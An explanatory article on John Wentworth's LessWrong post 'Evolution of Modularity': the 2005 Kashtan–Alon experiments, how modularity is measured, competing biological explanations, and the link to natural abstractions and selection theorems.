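# John Wentworth's "Evolution of Modularity" and why selected systems become modular

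## Background: what modularity is, and the 2005 experiments that evolved it

John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), published the short post *Evolution of Modularity* on the forum LessWrong in November 2019. The post draws on a chapter of the biologist Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. It starts from the puzzle that organisms consist of parts that work more or less separately, whereas designs produced by simulated evolution on a computer are usually tangled.

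Laboratory experiments show that organisms are modular. Biologists can fuse a piece of one protein to another protein, and the piece still does its job. They can swap a bacterium's receptor circuits so that it swims towards a different chemical, and they can make a fly grow legs where its antennae should be by manipulating certain genes. None of this would work if every part of the organism depended closely on every other part.

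Wentworth came to the question partly through systems biology. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says that researchers can simulate a bacterium or a neural network in full detail and still not understand it, because too much is going on at once. A system that divides into parts is easier to understand, so it would help to know when selection produces such systems. Most of Wentworth's later work concerns natural abstractions, which are summaries of part of the world that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. They were still the main subject of *The Plan* (2025), the latest of Wentworth's yearly research updates.

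### Two kinds of selection

Simulated evolution starts with a population of random designs, each written as a string of bits that serves as its genome. A program scores each design's fitness on some task. Designs with high fitness leave copies in the next generation, and designs with low fitness disappear. Random mutations flip bits in the copies, and the program may also splice together the strings of two parents. Kashtan (2007), in *Varying Environments Can Speed Up Evolution*, a piece for lay readers, names the ingredients as replication, variation and selection, which also drive evolution in nature. Nadav Kashtan's doctoral research at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel produced the experiments behind Wentworth's post.

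Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, works on one design at a time. A neural network is a web of simple units, and each link between units has an adjustable strength called its weight. The training program calculates how the network's error would change if each weight moved a little, then moves all the weights a small step to lower the error. The steps are larger where the error changes more steeply. The program repeats this many thousands of times.

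In an interview with AXRP, Wentworth treats both procedures as cases of selection and expects some general principles to hold for whatever either one produces. This is a hypothesis, since mutation tries changes blindly while gradient descent follows a slope, and a result about one may not apply to the other.

### Putting a number on modularity

A module is a part of a system whose elements interact much more with each other than with the rest, and modularity is the degree to which a system divides into modules. To measure it, researchers draw the system as a network, with nodes for the elements (genes, neurons, logic gates) and links for the interactions, and then score a proposed division of the nodes into groups. The standard score is Q, which Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced:

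Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups. L is the number of links in the network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link-ends attached to that group's nodes. Fortunato (2007), in *Quality functions in community detection*, explains the first term as the share of all links that fall inside the group, and the second as the share expected there if every link were cut in half and the halves rejoined at random, so that each node kept its number of links. A group counts as a module when the first term exceeds the second.

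Take two triangles joined by a single link. There are six nodes and 7 links. Each triangle has 3 internal links and 7 link-ends: two for each of its corners, and one more for the corner where the bridge attaches. With each triangle as a group, the chance term is (7/14)² = 1/4, and

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

Putting all six nodes into one group gives 7/7 − (14/14)² = 0. Without the second term, the highest score would always go to this division, which would reveal nothing about the network's structure. The Q of a network is the highest Q of any of its divisions. Newman and Girvan found that networks with strong community structure typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7.

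Raw Q is a poor way to compare different networks. The maximum Q tends to rise with network size, as Fortunato points out, and random networks can score surprisingly well. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, consider 200 nodes in which every pair has a 2% chance of a link. A random split into seven equal groups puts about 8 links inside each group. But there are so many ways to split 200 nodes that some division typically has about 36 links inside each group, giving a Q of roughly 0.5. That is higher than the Q of the two triangles, even though the random network has no structure.

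Kashtan and Alon used a rescaled version, Qm, in their 2005 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*:

Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Here Q_rand is the average Q of randomly rewired networks, and Q_max is the highest Q possible for a network whose nodes have the same numbers of links as those in the original network. A network with a Qm of 0 is no more modular than chance, and one with a Qm of 1 is as modular as such a network can be. Kashtan and Alon calculated Qm values between 0.54 and 0.58 for the network of genes that regulate one another in the bacterium *E. coli*, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and a signalling network in human cells.

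The rescaling does not fix every fault of Q. In one example from Fortunato, 30 tight clusters of five nodes stand in a ring, with a single link between neighbours. The obvious division into 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging the clusters in pairs scores 0.888, so a search for the highest Q would miss the real modules. This problem affects small modules in large networks and matters little for circuits of ten or so gates. Wentworth raised a more basic objection on AXRP, calling such measures "hacky" because they are based on the wiring, when they should measure the information that flows between the parts. In 2022 Wentworth knew of no good way to quantify that flow.

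### Evolving logic circuits

Kashtan and Alon evolved circuits out of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two signals, each 0 or 1, and gives 0 if both are 1 and otherwise gives 1; an engineer can build any logical function from enough of them. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and one output. In half of the experiment the goal was fixed, meaning that it stayed the same throughout the run:

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

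XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Its truth table, beside those of AND and OR, is this:

| X | Y | X XOR Y | X AND Y | X OR Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A correct circuit therefore outputs 1 only when X differs from Y and Z also differs from W.

The other half of the experiment used modularly varying goals (MVG), a sequence of goals that combine the same sub-goals in different ways. Every 20 generations, the operator in the middle of the formula switched between AND and OR, while the two XORs, the sub-goals, stayed the same. The two goals require different outputs for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect under one goal is wrong for half the inputs after a switch.

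| | Fixed goal | MVG |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found a perfect circuit | 36 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Generations needed | about 9,000 | about 1,400 |
| Modularity (Qm) | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Gates in the circuit | 10 | 11 |

Despite the constant switching, all the populations under MVG reached a perfect circuit, and they did so more than six times faster. Their circuits had three recognisable modules, one for each XOR and a third that computed AND or OR depending on the current goal. The modular design used one extra gate.

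The circuits' Qm of 0.54 falls at the bottom of the range for the biological networks. This doesn't show that the two became modular for the same reason, because Qm measures only how a network is wired. Kashtan's doctoral thesis gives a biological interpretation, in which a changing environment requires different combinations of the same basic functions, such as eating, moving and mating, at different times. The circuits show that goals of this kind can produce modules, but biological evidence is needed to determine whether they did so in living things.

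Two controls help identify the cause. When Kashtan and Alon switched between random goals that shared no sub-goals, no modules appeared, so change by itself is not enough. When they gave already modular circuits a fixed goal and added pressure for small size, the circuits lost their modularity within tens of generations. The size pressure probably sped up the loss, because the modular design is larger, but the result is still evidence against the idea that modules persist once they have evolved.

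### The retina task

The second experiment in the 2005 paper used small neural networks instead of circuits. Each network had a crude retina of eight pixels, four wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half counted as a right object. Under the fixed goal, the network had to report whether there was a left object AND a right object. Under MVG, the goal alternated between that and left OR right.

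The design is the same as in the circuit experiment, except that the sub-goal is pattern recognition instead of XOR. Networks that evolved under the fixed goal had a mean Qm of 0.15, compared with 0.35 under MVG. In the modular networks, each side of the image was processed by its own module, and a small final part combined the two modules' outputs.

This is the weaker of the two results. The gap in Qm is about half that of the circuits, and a 2022 attempt to reproduce the effect mostly failed. Kashtan and Alon evolved these networks by mutation and selection in a population of 600, without gradient descent, so this is not a result about modern machine learning.

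### Why switching goals favours modules

Under a fixed goal, a modular circuit has no advantage. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that non-modular solutions are far more numerous, so a blind search is more likely to find one, and that they are usually better too. A circuit needs fewer gates if one gate can serve two purposes. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because there are so many ways to add a connection between two modules that at least one almost always raises fitness.

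When the goal switches from AND to OR, both XOR modules in a modular circuit still give the right answers, and only the last module has to change. In Kashtan and Alon's circuits, this took rewiring two connections, few enough for mutation to find quickly. In a non-modular circuit, the gates that compute the XORs also help to combine them, so a mutation that repairs one function tends to break another, and the circuit needs many changes at once to work again. The modular circuits recover first and leave the most copies.

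The program never rewards modularity itself, since fitness depends only on the current goal. Over hundreds of goal switches, the population comes to consist of descendants of circuits that happened to be a few changes away from solving either goal. In these experiments, such circuits were modular.

This accounts for the modules but not obviously for the speed, which is what the 2009 model set out to explain. Kashtan and colleagues replaced the circuit with a square grid of numbers, a matrix A, which turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av. A goal specifies the outputs u that a given input should produce. The fitness of a matrix is

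F(A) = F₀ − |Av − u|² − ε × (sum of the squares of all entries in A)

where F₀ is the most that a perfect output can earn. The second term penalises wrong outputs. The third is a cost for large entries, by analogy with the cost to a cell of making proteins, and ε is small because getting the output right matters more than saving material. A matrix is modular when its non-zero entries form separate blocks along the diagonal, so that each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs. Evolution in the model is a climb: every entry changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness function. That is gradient descent with the sign reversed, although Kashtan and colleagues found similar behaviour with a genetic algorithm.

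The smallest version has two inputs and two outputs. Suppose the first goal is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The top row of the matrix, (a, b), satisfies this goal whenever a + b = 1, so the solutions form a line. The modular solution is (1, 0), where the first output depends only on the first input. But (½, ½) has a smaller penalty, because its squares sum to ½ rather than 1. The same holds for the bottom row, so the total penalty is 2ε for the modular matrix and ε for the best non-modular one. A fixed goal therefore leads to a matrix in which every output depends on every input.

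Suppose the second goal is to map (1, −1) to itself. The top row must now satisfy a − b = 1, and the solution with the lowest penalty, (½, −½), is again non-modular. The lines for the two goals cross only at (1, 0), the modular solution. If the goals alternate, the matrix moves towards each line in turn and ends up near the crossing.

Rapidly alternating goals speed up evolution because they remove a nearly flat stretch of the fitness landscape. Under a fixed goal, the matrix quickly reaches the line where all outputs are right, because wrong outputs lower fitness steeply. It then moves slowly along the line towards the point with the smallest penalty, because the only slope left comes from the penalty term and is proportional to ε. The time to reach the optimum therefore grows as 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the distance to the line shrinks at a rate of 4.02 per unit of time, and the remaining distance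 along it shrinks at a rate of only 0.02. When goals alternate rapidly, the line for one goal runs up the steep side of the other goal's landscape. The two landscapes average into one steep peak where the lines cross, and the matrix approaches it at a rate of 2.02, about a hundred times faster than it moves along the line under a fixed goal.

The gain from switching goals is therefore larger for problems that take longer to solve with a fixed goal. In simulated circuits, too, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed with a fixed goal.

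The model also reproduces both controls. With more than two dimensions, two randomly chosen goals almost never share a solution, and a matrix pulled back and forth between them satisfies neither. When the goals stop varying, a modular matrix moves back along the flat line and loses its modularity over a time of about 1/ε.

The model has gaps as an account of the circuit experiment, some of which Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge. Its landscape has no local peaks where a population could get stuck. A single matrix can also satisfy both of its goals at once, which no logic circuit can do for AND and OR, so they added a variant in which the two goals call for slightly different modules. The matrix then becomes modular and switches between the two versions. The slow step also differs. With a fixed goal, the model produces correct outputs almost at once and only trimming the costs is slow, whereas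 the circuits took thousands of generations to produce correct outputs.

The model separates faster evolution from modularity, which appear together in the simulations. Switching between goals speeds up evolution as long as the goals share a solution, but that solution is modular only if the goals also divide into the same separate parts. Some pairs of non-modular goals happen to share a solution, and switching between them speeds up evolution just as well but produces a non-modular matrix.

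## The 2019 post and the rival explanations from biology

*Evolution of Modularity* offers MVG as the reason that organisms are modular. Wentworth's argument has six steps:

1. Organisms are highly modular at many scales, from proteins to organs.
2. Genetic algorithms, the programs that carry out simulated evolution, usually produce tangled designs.
3. Natural evolution must therefore differ from the usual simulation in some way that favours modules.
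4. In Kashtan and Alon's experiments the difference lay in the goals: circuits became modular under MVG but not under a fixed goal.
5. The demands on living things also seem to vary in a modular way, and where demands hardly vary, modules are missing.
6. So "modularity in the system evolves to match modularity in the environment".

Most of this, including the biological examples behind step 5, comes from Alon's textbook. The wording of the closing formula is Wentworth's, and so is the blunt form of the prediction that variable sub-goals lead to modular structure and static ones to a mess.

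The experiments support only step 4. The conclusion also requires that demands in nature vary modularly and often enough, and that no other cause accounts for most of the modules in organisms.

### Three examples

Chemotaxis is the movement of bacteria towards some chemicals and away from others. Species differ in which chemicals matter to them, how much processing the signals need and how they trade speed against energy, and these requirements occur in various combinations. Bacteria have separate parts for sensing, processing and movement, as MVG predicts.

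Animals have to breathe, eat, move and reproduce. A new habitat may offer different food while the air stays the same, so MVG predicts a digestive system that can change without changing the lungs. By the same logic, systems serving two demands that always changed together would not need to be separate. One commenter on the post objected that many body parts have several functions, such as the mouth, which is used for eating, drinking, biting, speaking and breathing. Another replied that we should expect modules to be reused. If both single-purpose and multi-purpose parts count in favour of the theory, the example is a weak test of it.

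The ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell, is the counter-example. Its job hardly varies, so MVG predicts that it won't be modular inside, and most of its pieces indeed have no obvious function of their own. This is the most useful of the three examples because it shows what the theory rules out. The prediction covers only the ribosome's interior, though, and the ribosome is itself a module within the cell, with a single job. That fits the circuit experiments, in which the two XORs never changed but still became modules because the way the goal combined them kept changing. Wentworth's prediction about static sub-goals blurs the distinction between being a module and being modular inside.

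None of the examples includes a measurement of how the demands vary. Without one, someone can easily look at an animal's organs first and then divide its environment into demands that match them.

### Evidence from bacterial metabolism

Wentworth had seen no quantitative evidence that MVG describes real evolution, but Alon's own group had published some in 2007. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon) compared the metabolic networks of 117 species of bacteria. Each network's nodes were the chemicals in a cell's metabolism, and its links were the reactions that turn one chemical into another. The team ranked the species by habitat, from least to most variable: 35 live only with a host, 5 live in specialised places such as hot vents, 4 live in open water, 42 move between hosts and the outside world, 28 have several habitats, and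 3 live in soil.

Modularity, measured as Qm, rose with habitat variability, with a correlation of 0.63, which accounts for about 40% of the variation between species. But species in variable habitats also have larger networks. The correlation was still 0.59 when Parter and colleagues reduced every network to 60 nodes, but it fell to 0.24 when they instead removed the effect of size statistically. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the remaining variation.

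In the metabolic networks of species from variable habitats, a module usually corresponded to one function, while modules in species from constant habitats mixed several. Energy metabolism, which every species needs in every habitat, was less modular than the production of amino acids or vitamins, which a cell can sometimes get from its surroundings.

Comparing *E. coli* with its relative *Buchnera* shows how a module might disappear. *E. coli* has separate pathways for making histidine (an amino acid) and purines (components of DNA), although both produce the same intermediate chemical. Depending on its food, it may need only one of the pathways. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids, so it always has to make histidine. Its purine pathway can get the shared chemical from the histidine pathway, and the two have partly merged. MVG would predict this when a demand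 stops varying. However, bacteria in constant conditions also tend to lose genes generally, and one pair of species isn't enough to separate the two effects.

Even a solid correlation would be indirect evidence. The ranking describes how much a habitat varies, while MVG requires that it vary modularly. In the circuit experiments, random changes of goal produced no modules. Modularity could also be the cause of living in varied habitats, since species with modular networks may adapt more easily and so colonise more habitats, as Zhou and Nakhleh point out in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* (2012).

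The correlation disappeared when Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis with an updated reaction database, using 115 of the same species and the same habitat ranking. An older version of the database gave a rank correlation of 0.31, so the method could reproduce the effect, but the updated version gave −0.03.

Takemoto traced the change to missing data. The update gave the average network 59% more nodes and 69% more links. For bacteria confined to a host, it tended to add new pathways, which can form their own modules, but for species with variable habitats, more of the new links connected chemicals already in the network, which blurred existing modules. The original correlation was therefore probably an artefact of how much biochemists knew about each species.

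Across a larger set of 383 bacteria, modularity differed with growth conditions instead, and was somewhat lower in species that need oxygen and in those that live at very high temperatures. In *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, Takemoto and Borjigin (2011) had already found no link between modularity and habitat variability in archaea, single-celled organisms that form a separate domain of life. That is a weak test because archaeal habitats vary little.

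Takemoto does not rule out an effect of habitat, since the six-step ranking may be too crude to detect one. But by the time Wentworth wrote, the main statistical evidence for MVG in nature had not held up when re-examined, so "no quantitative evidence" was nearly accurate.

### Connection costs

In the comments on the post, Kaj Sotala raised the rival explanation that networks become modular because connections use up resources. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) had tested this idea in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, partly because nobody knew how many natural environments change modularly, or whether they change fast enough for MVG to matter.

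They used the retina task with a fixed goal, left AND right. Populations of 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations, in 50 runs for each of two conditions. Selection was for performance alone in one condition, and for both performance and low connection cost in the other. Connection cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. To give performance more weight, the program took cost into account only 25% of the time.

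Clune and colleagues then took networks that had reached perfect performance, switched the goal once and counted the generations until they were perfect again. The figures for modularity, performance and adaptation are medians:

| | Performance alone | Performance and low connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
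| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

These are raw Q scores, so they are not comparable with the Qm values of the 2005 experiments. The difference between the columns is still large, and it arose without any change of goal. The networks that evolved under a connection cost could also adapt quickly to a new goal, although they had never been selected for that ability.

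A separate search for good networks helps explain the result. The search found perfect networks at many combinations of connection cost and modularity, so selection for performance alone does not favour the modular ones. However, nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs are modular. Results were similar when connections were counted instead of measured by length, and when the positions of the inputs were shuffled, so the geometry of the retina was not essential.

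Connection costs can produce modules even when the task doesn't have parts. Clune and colleagues also evolved networks to report whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole retina. With a connection cost, these networks were less modular than on the ordinary retina task but more modular than without a cost. Modules that arise this way need not match anything in the environment, contrary to the post's conclusion.

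Wentworth replied that connection costs were plausible as a major cause of modularity in some systems, above all the human brain, but probably not the main cause across biology. If they were a tight constraint, organisms should devote a large share of their resources to connections, and most don't seem to. A bacterium, for instance, needs few copies of each signalling molecule, so making them takes few resources. Wentworth also thought the mechanism was too delicate to explain why modules occur in practically all known organisms and at many levels of organisation, since it works only when neither the cost nor the benefit of connections overwhelms the other.

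The argument about resources covers only some kinds of cost. Clune and colleagues also list signal delays, the limited number of places near a gene where regulating proteins can bind, and the limited surface on a protein for binding other proteins. None of these would appear in an organism's energy budget. But Clune and colleagues present such costs inside cells as hypotheses, and their strongest evidence comes from nervous systems and blood vessels.

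The experiment gives less support to Wentworth's claim that the balance between performance and cost is delicate. With a fixed goal, the results held even when the program took cost into account every time. But the program never subtracted cost from performance. It kept networks with different trade-offs between the two, so a network could not displace a more accurate one merely by having a lower cost. Natural selection has no such safeguard, so the balance may be harder to strike in nature.

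Whether a connection cost favours modules also depends on whether it rises more with the number of connections or with their strength. In the 2009 matrix model, a penalty on the squares of the entries favoured the non-modular row (½, ½) over the modular row (1, 0). A penalty on the number of links would reverse the preference, because the first row has two links and the second has one.

MVG is also sensitive to conditions, which is a problem if a universal feature needs a robust cause. Clune and colleagues found that connection costs produced more modularity than MVG did when the goal changed too slowly.

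### Modules for demands that do not fluctuate

Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, object that MVG cannot explain modules that face constant demands. Their example is the segment polarity network, a group of genes that gives each segment of an insect's body a front and a back. This robust module does similar work in many kinds of insect. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner find it unlikely that the demands on a fly's segments still fluctuate modularly, and in the simulations a module disappears once the goal stops varying.

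A defender of MVG might reply that segment polarity, like the XOR modules in the circuits, could remain a module if the demands on other parts of the fly kept changing. Insects provide some support for this, since different groups form their segments by quite different processes and then use much the same network. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, because something in an organism's surroundings is always changing.

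Espinosa-Soto and Wagner propose specialisation of gene activity as an alternative explanation. An animal's cells all have the same genes, but different parts of the body need different genes switched on. Their model has ten genes, each on or off, that activate or repress one another until the network settles into a stable pattern. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that could produce one particular pattern. For another 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both that pattern and a second one, depending on the starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five differed.

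Modularity rose in most of the 200 populations and stayed high for at least 10,000 generations in a longer test. The modules tended to match the division between the five constant genes and the five that switched. Selection removes links between the two groups because a gene that switches may disturb one that should stay constant, or a constant gene may stop another from switching. When all ten genes differed between the two patterns, modularity did not increase, although the populations still evolved to produce both.

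This resembles MVG in that the demands share some parts and differ in others. But under MVG the goals alternate, and the population has to mutate after each switch, whereas here a single genome has to meet all the demands at once. The environment doesn't have to change after the second pattern appears. A commenter on Wentworth's post made a similar point, that animals eat only some of the time, so the body must be able to switch an eating mode on and off while other parts keep working.

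Specialisation could also have explained the bacterial correlation, if that correlation had held up. A bacterium in a variable habitat adjusts its gene activity to its surroundings within its own lifetime, so it too needs one genome that can produce several patterns of activity. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) make the related argument that metabolic modules may be a by-product of having to survive in several chemical environments.

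There is some evidence that simultaneous demands produce modularity where alternating ones do not. In the host and parasite simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015), the target pattern of gene activity alternated, and modularity did not rise under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes affected the contest between host and parasite. But these simulations differed from Espinosa-Soto and Wagner's in how they represented genes and in what disturbed the networks, so the timing of the demands may not explain the different results.

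### The effect of mutation rules

Alon's group later found a route to modules that needs neither changing goals nor connection costs. Most simulations mutate an interaction by adding a random number to its strength. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) argue that multiplying by a random number is more realistic, because mutations change the energy of molecular binding roughly additively, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy.

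Their simplest example has two numbers, a and b, and a fixed goal of a + b = 1, which gives the same line of solutions as the 2009 model. Populations spread out along the line when mutations are additive, but gather near (1, 0) and (0, 1) when mutations are multiplicative. Multiplying a number that is close to zero changes it very little, so it tends to stay there. Weak links stay weak for the same reason, and the population ends up with the fewest links that still meet the goal.

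In a larger version, the product of two matrices had to equal a goal matrix, as when signals act on regulating proteins, which act on genes. Friedlander and colleagues kept the goal fixed but made it modular, so that each group of inputs affected only its own group of outputs. Populations reached high fitness with both kinds of mutation, but the two matrices became modular only with multiplicative mutations. Selection also could not be too strict, or populations got stuck on non-modular solutions.

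A general tendency to lose links does not make every system modular. When Clune and colleagues made mutations that removed a connection ten times as likely as mutations that added one, the retina networks selected for performance alone still did not become modular.

### Which explanations compete

The four mechanisms are compatible. Clune and colleagues found that MVG and connection costs together gave more modularity than either alone. They suggest that connection costs may create the first modules, which selection for rapid adaptation then strengthens. Friedlander and colleagues expect MVG to produce modularity under a wider range of conditions when mutations are multiplicative. Specialisation also seems to produce more modularity in sparse networks. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), selection for a second activity pattern raised modularity more when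 a network had fewer links.

The explanations are rival answers to what mainly causes modules in nature, because they require different conditions and differ on where modules should be missing.

| Explanation | Must the goal keep changing? | Must the demands have separable parts? | Where modules should be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVG | Yes | Yes | Where demands stay constant |
| Connection costs | No | No, but it helps | Where extra links are almost free |
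| Specialisation | No | Yes | Where a network needs only one activity pattern |
| Multiplicative mutations | No | Yes | Where the task has no separate parts |

Three of the four explanations can produce modules under constant demands, so a modular organism is not by itself evidence for MVG. The ribosome's interior may be tangled because its job never varies, as Alon's example assumes, or because building a protein is a single task that doesn't divide into parts. To decide between these, biologists would need a system whose task clearly divides into parts but has stayed constant for a very long time. MVG predicts that such a system would be tangled inside, while multiplicative mutations should make it modular.

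## From modules to natural abstractions and selection theorems

When LessWrong reviewed its best posts of 2019, Wentworth called *Evolution of Modularity* "one seed of a worldview". The worldview combines two ideas:

1. The universe "abstracts well", meaning that short summaries of its parts are enough for most purposes. This gives the universe itself a kind of modularity.
2. Systems with goals tend to evolve modules that reflect the structure of the universe.

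If both are right, organisms, human brains and trained neural networks should develop similar modules that correspond to the parts of the environment that matter to them. People who know that environment should be able to recognise what each module does. This would help alignment researchers, who could look inside an AI system and find concepts they already understand.

The conclusion goes well beyond the circuit experiments and depends on two further premises. The first is that training a network resembles selection under varied demands. Most networks train towards a single goal, such as predicting the next word of a text, so they seem more like the fixed-goal circuits. Varied training examples may not be enough to change this, because the fixed-goal circuits also had to handle 16 different inputs and still came out non-modular. For the premise to hold, differences between examples would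 have to act like changes of goal. They might do so in text prediction, since a recipe and a court ruling call for different combinations of skills, but the circuit experiments can't show whether they do.

The other premise is that the environment divides along lines that humans recognise. Kashtan and Alon guaranteed this in their experiments by writing the goals themselves. For the natural world, Wentworth relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis.

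### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth hypothesized that, for most systems, the information that matters far from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also hypothesized that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same low-dimensional summaries, and that these summaries are the concepts humans already use.

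In *The Plan*, Wentworth uses a box of gas as one example. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so an observer soon loses track of everything except what the collisions conserve. After that, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict what the gas will do, so a human, an alien and an AI would all be left with the same three numbers.

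*Natural Abstractions* (Lang, Jenner and Chan, 2023), a long summary and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because noise wipes out their effects before they reach the mouse.

These summaries are linked to modularity because they also mark where parts of the world can change independently. The rest of a gearbox depends on a gear's rotation speed but hardly at all on its material, so a mechanic can replace a steel gear with a brass one without redesigning the other parts. If most of the environment is like this, one part can change while the others stay the same, which is the kind of variation that produced modules in the circuit experiments.

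The link is plausible, but short summaries don't guarantee the separately varying demands that MVG requires. A single shared variable can affect every demand at once, as when a colder climate changes an animal's food, shelter and predators together.

Two networks could also hold much the same information about a gear without having matching modules, because they may divide that information up differently. Lang and colleagues point out that one mind might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights gives endless slightly different summaries. Wentworth's hypothesis therefore includes the claim that the summaries most minds use form a roughly discrete set.

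The evidence for convergence is mixed. In an interview with AXRP, Wentworth argues for it from how babies learn words. There are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, yet a baby needs only one or two examples of an apple, so it must already have a short list of things that words could refer to. This is evidence that humans, who have similar brains, share concepts, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds of mind. Lang and colleagues cite cases where different neural networks learned similar features, and others where networks with the same design and training data learned different representations.

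In the interview, Wentworth describes starting from bacteria and financial markets, and from the question of how to find goals and world models in a system's low-level workings, rather than from the circuit experiments. The mathematics behind the hypothesis concerns how information travels through the physical world. According to the telephone theorem, an early result, information can matter over long distances only if it is almost perfectly conserved along the way. Wentworth also draws support for the hypothesis from science and language, arguing in the slides of a talk on the subject that science could not work as it does if low-dimensional summaries were rare.

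The 2019 post supplied the other half of the worldview, about what happens inside a system under selection. Wentworth told AXRP that abstraction, which concerns the structure of the world, must be a separate concept from modularity, which concerns the structure of the system. The claim that selection makes the system's structure reflect the world's could turn out to be false only if the two concepts are separate.

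### Selection theorems

Wentworth wanted to support that claim with general results instead of a handful of simulations. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to find such results. A selection theorem describes what internal structure a selection process will favour in a broad class of environments.

The best-known examples are the coherence theorems of decision theory. Roughly, if nobody can drain money from a trader through a series of trades, the trader must behave as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Since selection works against waste, it should tend to produce such traders.

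Wentworth's own counterexample, from the AXRP interview, is an ideal financial market, which nobody can drain money from but which has no utility function. Suppose the traders in a market go from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. The rate at which they will then swap one for the other depends on which trades got them there, because those trades may have enriched the traders who prefer Apple or those who prefer Google. The coherence theorems assume that this history makes no difference. Theorems about modularity could likewise be correct but rely on assumptions that real systems don't meet.

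The programme was originally about agents. DragonGod, a reviewer on LessWrong, objected that some important AI systems, such as language models trained only to predict text, don't fit the usual picture of an agent, so the theorems should cover anything that an optimisation process produces. The question of modularity is already that broad, since it applies to both logic circuits and bacteria.

A system can perform perfectly without being modular. It could scramble all its inputs, compute with what looks like noise and unscramble the result at the end. Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, therefore looks at whether the optima that selection finds are also robust, meaning that they still work after a small change in the environment, and broad, meaning that they still work after a small change in the design's own parameters, such as a mutation.

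Wentworth counts the MVG experiments as a case of robustness because selection under modular variation favours designs that cope with that variation. This assumes that the environment is modular, which he expects to follow from the natural abstraction hypothesis. He knew of experiments but no general theorem. A project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, took up the problem.

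"Robustness" only loosely describes what happened in those experiments, though. The modular circuits recovered faster from a switch of goal, but they did not withstand it. Charlie Steiner made the related point, in the comments on Wentworth's post, that the genes that lay out an animal's body seem to let small mutations have large but useful effects, such as a whole extra body segment. A theorem about designs that change little when disturbed would not capture this.

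The argument from broad optima does not require the goal to change. If a module has hundreds of parameters but passes only a few numbers to the rest of the system, many changes to the parameters should leave those numbers unchanged, so the system keeps working. Selection finds broad optima more easily because more of the nearby designs are also good.

Wentworth, who calls these arguments "hand-wavy", adds a mathematical version. For a performance function f with two parameters x and y, the sharpness of a peak depends on

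D = f_xx × f_yy − (f_xy)²

where f_xx and f_yy measure how sharply performance curves as each parameter changes alone, and f_xy measures how much the two interact. Wentworth concludes that peaks are broadest when interactions are small, as they are between modules. The formula implies the opposite, because a larger D means a narrower peak. If f_xx and f_yy both have size 2, then D is 4 without any interaction and 3 with an interaction of size 1, and the region of nearly optimal settings is about 15% larger with the interaction. The 2009 matrix model shows why: its solutions formed a line because an increase in one entry could make up for a decrease in the other.

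The first version of the argument doesn't depend on this formula, so the mistake doesn't affect it. But parameters that compensate for one another also make an optimum broad, and they can be in different modules, so breadth alone isn't a reliable reason to expect modules.

### What natural latents leave open

The most developed part of Wentworth's research since then concerns natural latents, which make the idea of a natural abstraction precise. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent as a variable whose value can be worked out from any single part of a system and, once known, leaves the parts with no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas is an example because distant regions have the same temperature and are otherwise independent.

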